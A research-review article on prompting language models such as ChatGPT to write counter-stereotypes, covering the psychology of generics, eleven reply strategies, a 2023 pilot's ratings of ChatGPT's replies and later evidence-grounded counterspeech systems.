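# Prompting Language Models with Explicit Strategies to Write Counter-Stereotypes

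## Stereotypes, counter-stereotypes and the strategies for answering them

A stereotype is a belief that people have a trait because they belong to a social group, such as the belief that women are bad at science or that rich people are greedy. A counter-stereotype is a statement that challenges such a belief, for example by means of a statistic, a question, a joke, or a reminder that people of every group have the trait. Language models such as ChatGPT write text in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Since 2023, researchers have prompted these models to write counter-stereotypes, including a strategy instruction that specifies which of these approaches to use. The researchers then check whether the reply follows the instruction, whether it is true and inoffensive, and, more rarely, whether it has any effect on readers.

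Interest in answering stereotypes comes from a gap in content moderation. Platforms can delete hate speech under their own rules, but a stereotype such as "Women should be nice" rarely breaks a rule, so it stays up. People can still answer it with counterspeech, a reply that opposes hateful or harmful speech, which people wrote long before language models could. In *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) ran the first ChatGPT test of the eleven strategies listed below. They distinguish two audiences for a reply, the person who made the remark and the bystanders who read both. Earlier studies had found that people who make such remarks are hard to persuade and that bystanders are more responsive.

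### Replies and opposites

"Counter-stereotype" has a second meaning, and a search for the word turns up both. Researchers who test language models for bias often compare how probable a model finds a stereotype with how probable it finds the opposite sentence, and some of them call that opposite sentence a counter-stereotype or an antistereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, prompted two models for counter-stereotypes in this sense and got "are quiet and reserved" as the counterpart of "chatter constantly". Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, a test set of stereotypes from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, paired "Women are caring" with "Women are uncaring". They wrote the opposites for their 1,163 core stereotypes by hand and prompted models for some 3,900 further pairs. (They took the first 500 from DeepSeek-V3, because the safety training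 of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini got in the way of generating negative content.)

Sentences like these work in a bias test but would be very poor replies to a stereotype, because calling women uncaring does not defend them. Fraser and colleagues make the same point with "All women are neglectful", which contradicts "All women are nurturing" but is no improvement on it. Stepanova and colleagues themselves distinguish test sentences from replies. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues (2024) told participants in their rating study that a counter-stereotype is "not just the opposite" of a stereotype. The rest of this discussion is about replies.

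### Generics and essentialism

Most stereotypes are generics, or generalisations without a quantity, such as "women are shallow". The missing quantity makes them very hard to refute. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) notes that one boy who ignores trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". People also accept generics on weak statistical evidence. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, imagine a policy that 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support. People told these figures tend to reject "Most Democrats support it" but accept "Democrats support it".

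A generic can also encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share traits because of an inner nature. To study how children pick up this belief, psychologists invent groups the children cannot have heard of. In experiments that Rhodes and colleagues review, children looked through a picture book about people called Zarpies, with each page showing one Zarpie with one quirk. Some children heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who heard the generics were more likely to think that Zarpies are born that way and that an individual Zarpie could not be otherwise. Similar experiments found the effect in children from 4 to 9 and in adults, and it lasted at least several days.

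If the form of the sentence causes part of the harm, a reply in the same form may repeat it. "Girls can be good at math too", a common answer to "Boys are good at math", disputes the claim about math but still treats gender as a sensible way to sort people by ability. "Girls are as good as boys at math" also makes boys the standard, and Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, argue that it therefore suggests boys have more raw talent.

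Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes (2022), in *Speaking of Kinds*, tested two other kinds of correction on 497 children aged 4 to 7. One narrowed the generic to an individual (roughly, "Well, John is good at math"), and the other broadened it (roughly, "Well, lots of kids are good at math"). Narrowing weakened one part of essentialism, the belief that a group explains what its members are like. Broadening was the only correction that made children endorse gender norms less, meaning ideas about what boys and girls ought to do. Neither correction changed another part of essentialism, the children's beliefs about whether traits are inherited, and the effects on their guesses about other members of the group were mixed.

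Flatly denying a stereotype seems to work less well than limiting the claim to one individual. *Form Over Content* (2019), a conference summary, describes related experiments with 237 children aged 5 to 7. Some children heard the correction "Zarpies don't have striped hair", and others heard "No, THIS Zarpie has striped hair". Those who heard the flat denial believed more strongly that Zarpies share some inner cause, even though they could no longer say what Zarpies had in common.

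Outside the laboratory, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their children, aged 3 to 5. Parents' generics predicted essentialism and stereotyping in the children even when the generics contradicted a stereotype, as in "Girls are good at soccer too!" This finding is correlational, and Rhodes and colleagues report that parents with essentialist views produce more generics, so parents could also be passing on their beliefs in other ways.

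These findings probably apply less to social media, where few readers are young children, than the advice to parents suggests. Adults pay more attention to what a generic claims. Rhodes and colleagues cite findings that adults come to see a group's traits as innate after a series of biological generics but not after a series of social ones. Psychologists also disagree about the children. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020), generics led children from 4 to 9 to explain a trait by group membership 87% of the time, but the study's title contradicts the idea that seeing a group as a kind brings belief in an essence. The argument against "girls can be good at maths too" is a good reason to test other wordings on adults, but it doesn't settle which wording works best.

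### Kinds of stereotype

A reply that suits one stereotype may be hopeless against another, and Fraser and colleagues therefore sort stereotypes along three lines.

A descriptive stereotype is about how a group is ("Men are aggressive"), while a prescriptive one is about how it should be ("Men should never cry"). The difference matters most for factual replies, because statistics on how often men cry cannot refute the claim that they should never do so.

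Stereotypes can also be negative ("Christians are intolerant") or positive ("Asian students are good at math"). Positive stereotypes do harm too, for example by contributing to inequalities between groups. They are awkward to answer because praising the group, one of the eleven strategies, is more or less what the stereotype already does.

The last distinction is statistical accuracy. "Men are stronger than women" is true of averages, while "Muslims are terrorists" is false. Fraser and colleagues call the first type "more accurate" rather than "accurate", since no trait holds for every member of a group. The label is hard to apply because, as the Democrats example shows, a generic doesn't specify how many people it covers. Whether "Muslim women wear hijab" counts as accurate depends on the number one reads into it. A model therefore has to interpret such a sentence before it can find facts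 against it.

### The eleven strategies and their names

The largest part of Fraser and colleagues' list of strategies comes from a taxonomy of counterspeech that Susan Benesch and colleagues published in 2016. Its eight strategies are facts, hypocrisy or contradictions, warnings of consequences, affiliation with the speaker, denouncing, images, humour and tone. Fraser and colleagues kept six, leaving out images, the hostile tone, and affiliation, since a machine can hardly claim to belong to the speaker's group. In a follow-up, Benesch's group found some evidence that denouncing, warnings of offline consequences, humour and empathy were the most effective, while facts and hostility tended to escalate the dispute. They added that a short-term success, such as an author deleting a comment, may be weak evidence of a lasting change in attitude.

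The perspective-taking strategy comes from the psychology of prejudice reduction, where Todd and colleagues (2011) had tested it in an experiment. The same field also reinforced two strategies from Benesch. Counter-examples include what she calls "contradictions", and denouncement resembles the psychologists' technique of reminding people of egalitarian goals. Another influence was work on microinterventions, which are replies to microaggressions. Microaggressions are brief everyday slights that people often commit without noticing. Sue and colleagues (2019) give a microintervention four possible goals: to make the hidden slight visible, to disarm it, to educate the person who committed it, and to seek outside support.

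The remaining strategies come from research on language technology. Critical questions appear in a 2019 collection of counterspeech that Chung and colleagues commissioned from NGO workers. Emphasis on positive qualities appears in earlier work by Fraser and colleagues (2021). Both broadening strategies appear in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023).

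| Strategy | What the reply does | Invented reply to "Women are bad at science" | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncement | Labels the statement a stereotype and says that stereotyping is wrong | "That's a stereotype, and judging people that way is wrong." | Benesch; also egalitarian goals and the microintervention goal of making the slight visible |
| Counter-facts | Gives facts or statistics that contradict the stereotype | "Women earn about half of US bachelor's degrees in science and engineering." | Benesch; also the microintervention goal of educating |
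| Counter-examples | Names members or subgroups of the target group who lack the trait | "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences." | Benesch's "contradictions", merged with the psychology of counter-examples |
| Humour | Defuses the remark or shows that it is absurd | "Who's going to break it to Marie Curie?" | Benesch |
| Warning of consequences | Points out harm to the speaker, the group or society | "Girls who hear this drop physics." | Benesch |
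| Empathy for the speaker | Acknowledges the speaker's experience before disagreeing | "I see why you'd think so if all your lecturers were men, but gender doesn't decide ability." | Benesch |
| Critical questions | Asks the speaker to examine the belief | "How many women scientists have you worked with?" | Chung and colleagues |
| Broadening exceptions | Names people or groups outside the target group who also have the trait | "Plenty of men are bad at science too." | Allaway and colleagues |
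| Broadening universals | Says that anyone can have the trait, whatever their group | "Anyone can be bad at science." | Allaway and colleagues |
| Emphasising positive qualities | Praises the target group | "Women are inventive and persistent." | Fraser and colleagues' 2021 work |
| Perspective-taking | Asks the speaker to imagine being in the target group | "How would you feel if people doubted your results because of your gender?" | Todd and colleagues |

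In light of the research on generics, the strategies differ in whether they still refer to a group. "Women are inventive and persistent" is a generic about women, and "Plenty of men are bad at science too" still divides people into men and women. Broadening universals drops the group altogether, so it is the closest to the broadening that worked on children's gender norms.

Other studies use different names for much the same strategies. Allaway and colleagues test five counter-statements and label them with short codes. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) uses its own six codes to study which strategies people find convincing and which ones people and models use.

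| Name used here | Allaway and colleagues | Mun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-examples | DIR-IND (individuals), DIR-GRP (subgroups) | CNTR-EXS |
| Broadening exceptions | ALT | ALT-GRP |
| Broadening universals | LOTS | BROAD (loose match) |
| Denouncement | TOL (loose match) | GEN-DEN |
| Emphasising positive qualities | none | ALT-QUAL (loose match) |
| No equivalent among the eleven | none | EXTERNAL |

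The loose matches need care because they could account for a good part of the apparent disagreement between studies. Against "Women are shallow", BROAD's example sentence says that women's personalities differ as much as those of any other group, which is a claim about variety rather than a claim that everyone can be shallow. ALT-QUAL names qualities relevant to the accusation, such as "intelligent, profound, and multi-dimensional", so general praise of women or an unrelated positive word like "fun" would not qualify. TOL is a fixed sentence, "All groups of people deserve tolerance", which appeals to a value without calling anything a stereotype. EXTERNAL explains where the stereotype came from, for example a history of sexism, and its closest match is counter-facts. Humour, warnings, empathy, critical questions and perspective-taking have no counterpart in either set of codes.

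### Psychological evidence and its limits

Fraser and colleagues summarise a well-known experiment on counter-examples, in which Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001) showed participants pictures of admired Black people, such as Denzel Washington, and despised white people, such as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. The participants' racial bias then fell on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task used to infer how strongly a person links two concepts, but their explicit bias did not. One possible reason is that people can treat Denzel Washington as an exception and keep the stereotype. Kunda and Oleson documented this habit in 1995, and Allaway and colleagues cite it as a reason to look beyond counter-examples.

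Todd and colleagues (2011) tested perspective-taking by having participants write from the point of view of a Black person, and found less anti-Black bias on the IAT afterwards. This exercise takes much more effort than reading a one-sentence reply, which the reader can scroll past.

The evidence on egalitarian goals is similar. Wyer (2010) emphasised egalitarian norms to participants, who then showed less avoidance of gay people and African-Caribbean people. Blincoe and Harris (2009) primed white students with the idea of cooperation, political tolerance or respect, and the cooperation group showed significantly lower racial bias on the IAT. Neither experiment tested telling a stranger online that stereotyping is wrong, so both offer at best indirect support for denouncement.

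These are single experiments, mostly about race. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants, on bias and on other topics such as addiction. It used a network meta-analysis, which can compare many procedures even if no single study tested them side by side. Procedures that link concepts together, invoke goals or strain people's mental resources changed implicit measures the most, which is mildly encouraging for counter-examples and denouncement. But the effects were often under 0.3 standard deviations, and the team found signs that the published figures are too high. Explicit attitudes changed less and behaviour hardly at all, and the changes in implicit measures did not explain the changes in either.

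Most of the pooled studies used one short session. Forscher told the University of Arkansas, in *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*, that "barely any" of them had even tried to measure change over time. A single reply on social media is also a brief, one-off exposure, so the studies give reason to expect a small shift of unknown duration.

Some field evidence is more encouraging. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe an experiment by Palffy and colleagues (2023), who presented role models and counter-stereotypical framing to adolescents choosing an occupation. More young women applied for typically male technical and scientific jobs, but the number of young men who applied for care work did not rise. This result is consistent with the 2019 warning by FitzGerald and colleagues that a method which works for one pair of groups may fail for another.

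### Language models before ChatGPT

Two projects used language models to help write such replies before anyone instructed ChatGPT to follow a strategy. Their models are now several generations old.

Ashida and Komachi (2022), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions*, wanted to know whether a handful of examples in the prompt could replace the thousands that earlier systems needed for training. They compared GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 (in its text-davinci-001 version). Nejadgholi and colleagues later described the work as a comparison of zero-shot prompts, which contain no example, with few-shot prompts, which contain several. The original paper describes something slightly different: a chatbot-style prompt with one example, and a few-shot prompt with five pairs of offensive post and expert reply, one each for antisemitism, homophobia,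 Islamophobia, misogyny and racism. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo wrote poor replies from the one-example prompt, so the main experiment used the few-shot version. (The paper is also inconsistent about its size. Its abstract counts 348 messages and its introduction 696, exactly twice as many.)

Three crowd workers rated each reply for offensiveness, stance (whether it opposed the post) and informativeness. GPT-3 did best. All the models did worse against microaggressions than against hate speech, and more than half of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo's replies to microaggressions were offensive or did not disagree with the post.

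Ashida and Komachi did not tell the models which strategy to use, and most replies presented facts. Many of GPT-3's replies contained the phrases "no evidence" and "in fact". When a post claimed that children with Down syndrome cannot cope in normal schools, GPT-3 answered that no evidence supports this and that many such children excel there. The raters judged this reply safe, opposed to the post and informative, but Ashida and Komachi class it as partly hallucinated, or made up, because hardly anyone can guarantee that no evidence exists. Their informativeness scale did not measure whether the information was true. They left comparing strategies to future work.

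Allaway and colleagues did compare strategies, but gave the model a much smaller role. They took 227 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where human annotators had added an implied statement to each post, a short sentence spelling out the stereotype behind it. They split each stereotype into a group, a relation and a quality ("Scots", "are", "drunkards") and filled in templates. ALT swaps in another group and hedges the verb, as in "Americans can also be drunkards". LOTS does the same with "Lots of people". GPT-3 only continued lists, for example by adding five women after five example men. A separate classifier then chose the three names most likely to make a true and relevant exception for the DIR statements.

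The system fairly often gave wrong counterexamples. It offered Kenyan marathon runners, Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as Ethiopians who disprove a slur against Ethiopians. Reynolds was one of the five men given as examples in the prompt, so GPT-3 had probably copied his name from there.

Crowd workers then acted as content moderators and picked the most convincing and second most convincing of the five statements. Some saw only the post, some only the stereotype, and some both. LOTS was the most popular overall, TOL came second among first choices, and ALT came second among second choices. The direct exceptions came last. Their errors don't seem to explain the low ranking, because the order stayed the same when Allaway and colleagues counted only the statements that raters had not marked as incorrect. Raters who saw the stereotype spelled out chose LOTS more often and TOL less often.

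There are several reasons not to rely on this ranking. Allaway and colleagues ran no significance tests, saying they were exploring a range of strategies rather than looking for the best one. Most of their raters were white or male, while most of the people targeted by the stereotypes were neither. Every statement, whichever strategy it used, also opened with "Actually, this is a generalization about" the group. That opening is already a mild denouncement, so the study compared five things one might add to it.

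Raters who agreed with the stereotype liked LOTS even more than the others did, and they liked direct exceptions and TOL less. This could mean that broadening reaches the people it is most important to reach, or that these people can accept it without giving up the stereotype. Someone who thinks that women are vain can accept that lots of people are vain and still think it of women. Raters' preferences between sentences can't show which explanation is right.

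### From the prompt to the reader

A model prompted to answer "Women are bad at science" with counter-facts may write something else, such as a plea for tolerance. Strategy adherence is whether the text uses the strategy that the prompt asked for. A study that doesn't check this can end up ranking strategies the model never used. A reply that does follow the instruction may still be false or offensive, possibly to a group the stereotype never mentioned. Fraser and colleagues asked whether a reply was believable rather than true, because checking facts takes a long time and they expected most readers not to do it. Believability and truth can differ widely, as the Down syndrome reply shows.

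Perceived effectiveness is how well raters think a reply would work. The popularity of LOTS is a finding of this kind. A measured effect is a change in readers' bias or behaviour relative to a control group. Measuring one requires readers who don't know what the researchers hope to find, a test before or after, and enough people to detect effects as small as those in Forscher and colleagues' pool. Four raters can judge adherence in an afternoon, but an experiment on readers needs hundreds of people, which partly explains why the first studies of strategy instructions use only ratings.

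## Eleven strategy instructions tested on ChatGPT in 2023

Fraser and colleagues intended their test as a pilot to narrow eleven strategies to the few that deserved a larger study with ordinary readers, and to see whether ChatGPT could write counter-stereotypes at all. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and is now several generations old.

### The prompts

Ten of the eleven prompts begin with "Counter the stereotype", quote the stereotype, and add a phrase describing the strategy. The prompt for denouncement begins with "Denounce" instead. All eleven end with "Limit your response to one sentence. Use tweet style." These limits keep the reply short enough for social media, the setting Fraser and colleagues had in mind.

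They paired each of the 11 strategies with each of 18 common North American stereotypes, for a total of 198 prompts. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to 0.7. At that setting, the same prompt can produce different replies. In earlier runs, the jokes and critical questions sometimes changed completely from one run to the next, while the replies for certain other strategies hardly changed.

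The table gives the phrase that sets each strategy apart and ChatGPT's reply to "Women are natural caretakers", mostly paraphrased. The last column gives any objection the raters had.

| Strategy | Phrase in the prompt | ChatGPT's reply | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncement | "Denounce the statement … as a stereotype" | Women have no inborn inclination to care, and the roles society gives them perpetuate the stereotype | None |
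| Counter-facts | "by presenting statistical counter-facts" | 27% of women provide unpaid care to relatives, compared to 31% of men | Implausible |
| Counter-examples | "with examples of real people" | Jane Goodall has devoted her life to chimpanzees | Wrong strategy |
| Humour | "by using humor" | Women may be natural caretakers, but they can't assemble IKEA furniture | Potentially offensive |
| Warning of consequences | "by warning of the consequences of spreading this stereotype" | People may expect women to do the caring, whether or not they want to or can | None |
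| Empathy for the speaker | "by expressing empathy to the people believing in this" | The belief is understandable, but gender doesn't determine who can or wants to care | None |
| Critical questions | "with a thought-provoking question to the reader" | What about women who don't want to be caretakers, and men who do? | None |
| Broadening exceptions | "by broadening the statement to include other groups that have this trait" | Anyone with a nurturing personality, regardless of gender, is a natural caretaker | Wrong strategy |
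| Broadening universals | "by broadening the statement to include all people that have this trait" | People with a strong caretaking trait are valuable, regardless of gender | None |
| Emphasising positive qualities | "by listing positive characteristics of the group" | Women are natural leaders, problem-solvers and innovators | None |
| Perspective-taking | Asks the speaker to imagine being in the target group | Would you like to be pigeonholed because of your gender? | None |

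Four of the eleven replies failed. The figures on unpaid care are reversed, since women do more of it than men in nearly every country with data. Even correct figures wouldn't have helped much, because the number of women who look after relatives doesn't show whether they do so by nature, and "natural" is the word that most needs disputing.

The reply about Jane Goodall, the primatologist, would suit "Women are bad at science", but it is useless against this stereotype. ChatGPT chose an admirable woman, but not one who lacks the stereotyped trait, and a life spent protecting chimpanzees even sounds rather like caretaking. The joke about furniture treats the original stereotype as true and adds another with the hashtag #justcalltheguy.

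A poor reply could also pass. ChatGPT's praise for women as "natural leaders" is itself a generic and keeps the word "natural". It passed because raters at this stage checked only whether a reply followed the instruction, avoided offensive content and made no doubtful claims.

### How the researchers rated the replies

The four researchers rated the replies themselves, in two stages. They first judged whether each reply used the strategy in the prompt, whether it might offend anyone, and whether it was "believable or bogus". Only replies that passed all three checks went on to the second stage.

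The raters judged how effective each reply was likely to be by imagining a bystander who comes across the stereotype and the reply on social media. They didn't try to predict what would change the speaker's mind, since the researchers assumed that most raters did not hold these stereotypes. A reply scored 1 if it was one of the best possible responses, 0 if it was OK but could be better, and −1 if it was not a good response. Because this was the most subjective part of the work, the researchers averaged the four scores for each reply instead of taking the majority view.

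In the first stage, ChatGPT handled most strategies with little difficulty. Only humour produced potentially offensive replies. Over a third of the jokes were potentially offensive, though none was obscene or openly hateful. The raters didn't require the jokes to be funny, and more would have failed if they had. In some jokes ChatGPT wrote as if it belonged to the group, as in "Just because I'm Native American doesn't mean I have a drinking problem", followed by a remark about fermented berries. Fraser and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT should not claim to belong to any human social group.

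The figure for humour is rough. Over a third of 18 jokes means at least seven, and seven out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 60%. The jokes also varied so much between runs that another 18 could easily have looked better or worse.

### Why broadening exceptions failed

ChatGPT got broadening exceptions wrong over 70% of the time, far more often than any other strategy. At least 13 of the 18 replies therefore didn't follow the instruction, often using broadening universals instead. ChatGPT also sometimes got counter-examples, counter-facts and broadening universals wrong.

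Fraser and colleagues think the task itself was hard. An exception to "Rich people are greedy" could be a person known for being both poor and greedy, but few people are famous for that. ChatGPT instead gave a broadening universal, answering that greed "is not exclusive to the rich" and that people of every socioeconomic status can be selfish.

The difficulty applies to individuals, but the strategy also allows groups, and another group is easy to name. Allaway and colleagues used a template that needs no research, as in "Americans can also be drunkards". ChatGPT did something similar for the stereotype about Native Americans and alcohol when it wrote that "many other ethnic and cultural groups" have the same problem.

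The wording of the prompts may explain more of the failures. The two broadening prompts differ only in the phrases "other groups" and "all people", and neither contains an example. Someone who had never heard of the two strategies could easily take the prompts for the same request. The prompt for broadening universals also describes its strategy poorly, since "all people that have this trait" covers only those who already have it.

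ChatGPT's reply about valuable people with "a strong caretaking trait" follows this wording quite closely and does not include the claim that anyone can be a caretaker. The raters still accepted it as a broadening universal. They rejected the very similar reply to the other prompt because it was also a broadening universal.

Repeating the test with the same model and stereotypes, but with an instruction something like "Name another group that also has this trait", could help separate the two explanations. If ChatGPT then did much better, the original wording was largely at fault. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that their phrasing affected the replies, and they report results for only one final wording per strategy. The 70% failure rate therefore applies to one instruction and may be a poor measure of how hard the strategy is.

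### Believable and true

Nearly all the replies looked believable. The one exception Fraser and colleagues mention is the claim that men do more unpaid care than women. They checked the counter-facts and counter-examples as well as they could, and found that about 40% of the facts were wrong or impossible to verify.

The gap is so wide because raters judging believability catch only the errors that clash with what they already know. Most people have some idea of who looks after elderly parents, so the figures on care stood out, but hardly anyone knows how many Jewish households are poor. Fraser and colleagues give "9.3% of Jewish households live in poverty" as an example of a claim that could be true for one country, year and definition of poverty and false for another. ChatGPT rarely cited a source, so readers often couldn't tell which country, year or definition a figure referred to.

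The 40% figure includes facts that nobody could confirm, so the share that were false may be lower. It also comes from only 36 replies, written under two of the eleven strategies. ChatGPT made factual claims under other instructions too. When it denounced the stereotype that Black people are less intelligent, it added that research had repeatedly debunked the idea. That claim is safe, but replies written without the counter-facts prompt can still contain facts that need checking.

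A statistic can be true and still make a bad counter-stereotype. To counter "Muslims are terrorists", ChatGPT wrote that "Less than 0.1% of Muslims" had been involved in terrorism-related activities, and credited a study by the University of North Carolina. The raters accepted this in the first stage because "less than" covers any smaller number. In the second stage they rated it extremely poor because it seemed to greatly overstate the real share. 0.1% of the world's roughly two billion Muslims would be two million people, and a reader who takes that percentage as roughly right may well find Muslims more frightening. Fraser and colleagues suggest that a model without reliable statistics may do better to stick to general statements.

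### Which replies the raters preferred

The three top strategies were warning of consequences, empathy and denouncement. The raters thought denouncement works because it "names and shames" a remark as racist or sexist, and most people don't want to think of themselves as either. A warning also explains the harm. For example, ChatGPT replied to "Homeless people are dangerous" by saying that the stereotype marginalises homeless people and gets in the way of solutions.

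Counter-facts, critical questions, broadening universals and perspective-taking did slightly better than "OK". The raters found some of the universals too generic. Some of the questions made no sense, and others had an obvious answer that would confirm the stereotype.

Broadening exceptions and praising the group were both rated slightly below "OK". The praise often had nothing to do with the stereotype. For example, ChatGPT countered "Muslim women wear hijab" by calling Muslim women educated, strong and kind-hearted. Humour and counter-examples also did badly. The jokes often weren't funny or didn't make sense, and the raters felt that readers would dismiss one or two people who don't fit a stereotype as exceptions.

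The ratings also depended on the type of stereotype. Broadening exceptions did much worse against negative stereotypes, probably because the reply attributes a bad trait to somebody else. Saying that other ethnic groups also have problems with alcohol is rude to those groups. Empathy did better against positive stereotypes than negative ones, since the raters thought it wrong to sympathise with very hostile views. "I understand why you think Canadians are polite" is harmless, but the same reply to the claim that Muslims are terrorists is not.

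For prescriptive stereotypes, the raters gave higher scores to denouncement, warnings, empathy, broadening universals and critical questions. The increase was striking for critical questions, which they had rated about neutral overall. One of the better questions asked why women should put being "nice" ahead of standing up for their beliefs, which makes the speaker justify a rule that is hard to defend.

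Counter-facts have the opposite problem. In reply to "Men should never cry", ChatGPT wrote that men cry between 6 and 17 times a year on average. Some raters found this ineffective because it doesn't address whether men should cry. A person who disapproves of men crying could even read the figure as evidence of how bad things have become.

The raters found counter-facts more effective against the more accurate stereotypes, which is more surprising because one would expect facts to work best against a falsehood. The likely reason is the tiny sample. Fraser and colleagues labelled only three stereotypes as accurate (Swedish people are blonde, men are stronger than women, Muslim women wear hijab) and three as inaccurate (Black people are less intelligent, homeless people are dangerous, Muslims are terrorists). The average for the inaccurate ones therefore includes at most three counter-facts,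 one of which was the 0.1% reply. If the other two had scored 0.5 each, a single score of −1 would have pulled the average of all three down to 0.

All three inaccurate stereotypes are also insults, while none of the accurate ones is clearly negative. Even with more replies, this comparison couldn't show whether accuracy or hostility caused the difference in results. The results for prescriptive stereotypes also come from just three sentences, two of them about gender, but the raters' explanation for those results makes sense on its own.

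### Problems with the ranking

The ranking covers only the replies that passed the first stage. It shows how good a strategy looked when ChatGPT got it right, which is of limited use to someone who wants to post whatever the instruction produces. If every failed reply had counted as −1, broadening exceptions would have averaged −0.44 even if its five remaining replies had all been perfect.

The first stage also left the strategies with different sets of stereotypes. Broadening exceptions was left with at most five of the 18, while a strategy that ChatGPT could follow easily might have kept all 18. If those five were mostly negative stereotypes, on which this strategy does worst, its average would look worse than it should.

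Another difficulty is that the most successful replies borrowed from other strategies. The raters noticed that replies rarely used empathy alone. In one reply, ChatGPT expressed understanding for the belief that men are stronger than women, then added that strength comes in many forms, and this second point was most of its argument. The denouncement that mentioned research was partly an appeal to evidence. Broadening universals may have seemed weak alone but helped some of the empathetic replies score highly.

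The hashtags also make the strategies slightly harder to compare. "Tweet style" led ChatGPT to add #BreakTheStereotype to a critical question and #NoToStereotypes to a perspective-taking exercise, so these replies also contain a small denouncement. Allaway and colleagues had the same problem with the fixed opening of their statements.

The raters had drawn up the list of strategies themselves, and they knew which one each reply was meant to use because they had just judged whether it did. They also study stereotypes professionally, so they may like a reply that calls something a stereotype more than most readers would. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and not representative of society. They add that perspective-taking, which didn't convince the raters as bystanders, might still be useful for people who hold the stereotype.

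They recommended further testing of denouncement, warnings and empathy, and advised against using ChatGPT for humour, counter-facts, counter-examples and broadening exceptions. This shortlist was reasonable for a pilot, but a larger panel later preferred other strategies, and in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) chose counter-facts and broadening universals for their experiment on readers. Much of the case against counter-facts had been ChatGPT's unreliability, which later systems might be able to fix.

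### Giving the model evidence

No published study seems to have rerun all eleven instructions on a newer model. Nejadgholi and colleagues used ChatGPT again in 2024. The closest work on newer models, *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), describes the stereotype in the prompt and doesn't compare the eleven strategies. Whether a current model would still mix up the two broadening prompts is therefore unknown, though testing this would take little work.

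Researchers have studied factual accuracy much more, but simply asking a model for facts still seems to be a bad idea. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lisker and colleagues asked a model for fact-based replies to conspiracy theories without giving it sources. The replies were generic and often contained made-up information.

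The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the message and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its reply. Damo, Cabrio and Villata built such a collection from 32,792 United Nations and European Union documents for *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025). For each hateful message, their system finds three relevant paragraphs, summarises them, and has a model write a reply of at most two sentences.

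They tested four models with and without this evidence. Twenty-six volunteers rated replies to ten hateful messages for factuality on a scale from 1 to 3 and said whether they found each reply effective.

| Model | Factuality without evidence | Factuality with evidence | Effective without evidence | Effective with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 | 2.50 | 66% | 76% |
| Command-R 7B | 1.85 | 2.25 | 46% | 66% |
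| Mistral 7B | 1.77 | 2.16 | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.89 | 2.41 | 57% | 73% |

Evidence improved both scores for every model. But the factuality score measures whether a reply adds facts and whether they are accurate, so a reply with no facts could score low without being false. Volunteers also judge the accuracy, so a believable falsehood could again score well.

Damo and colleagues also used a classifier to compare the replies with the evidence. For GPT-4o mini with the best search method, the classifier gave an average probability of 4% that the evidence contradicted the reply, 31% that it supported the reply, and 65% that it did neither. The low figure for contradiction is good, but the 65% is harder to interpret because it could reflect harmless explanation or invented detail. Damo and colleagues warn that the replies may still contain unsupported claims.

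A lot depends on whether the search finds the right passage. In *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) worked with 23 experts from fact-checking organisations and NGOs to build 2,015 fictional dialogues in which a counterspeaker replies to someone spreading hate and misinformation. The experts marked the passages that support the replies, so the team could compare how one model, Qwen3 8B, performed with no evidence, with passages found by a search, and with the passages the experts had marked.

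Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how faithful the replies were to the experts' evidence, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 with no evidence, 3.1 with the search results and 4.1 with the right passages. Replies written from the search results scored 4.5 when compared with those results instead. So Qwen3 mostly stuck to the passages it was given, but they were often the wrong ones. Even the best search method placed a right passage among its first ten results only about 60% of the time. Evidence also made the replies slightly less relevant to the message (about 4.5, down from 4.7), which Bonaldi and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off. Faithfulness is much closer to truth than believability is, though not quite the same, since a reply can contain a true fact that isn't in the evidence.

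Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, describe a system that searches the web for facts only when a message contains misinformation, conspiracy theories or stereotypes. It doesn't search for dehumanising language or expressions of disgust, where statistics would be irrelevant. The system uses a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in two roles. In one role, the model sorts the message into one of five categories and writes a search query. In the other, it writes the reply. Nath and colleagues report about 12% better factual accuracy than the strongest competing systems.

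They also checked 100 pieces of retrieved evidence by hand and found that 92% came from institutional or mainstream sources. This suggests that most of the sources were reliable, but it doesn't show that the replies reported them correctly. Because the system treats stereotypes as a single category, it might well respond to "Men should never cry" by searching for statistics on crying, the mistake ChatGPT made in 2023.

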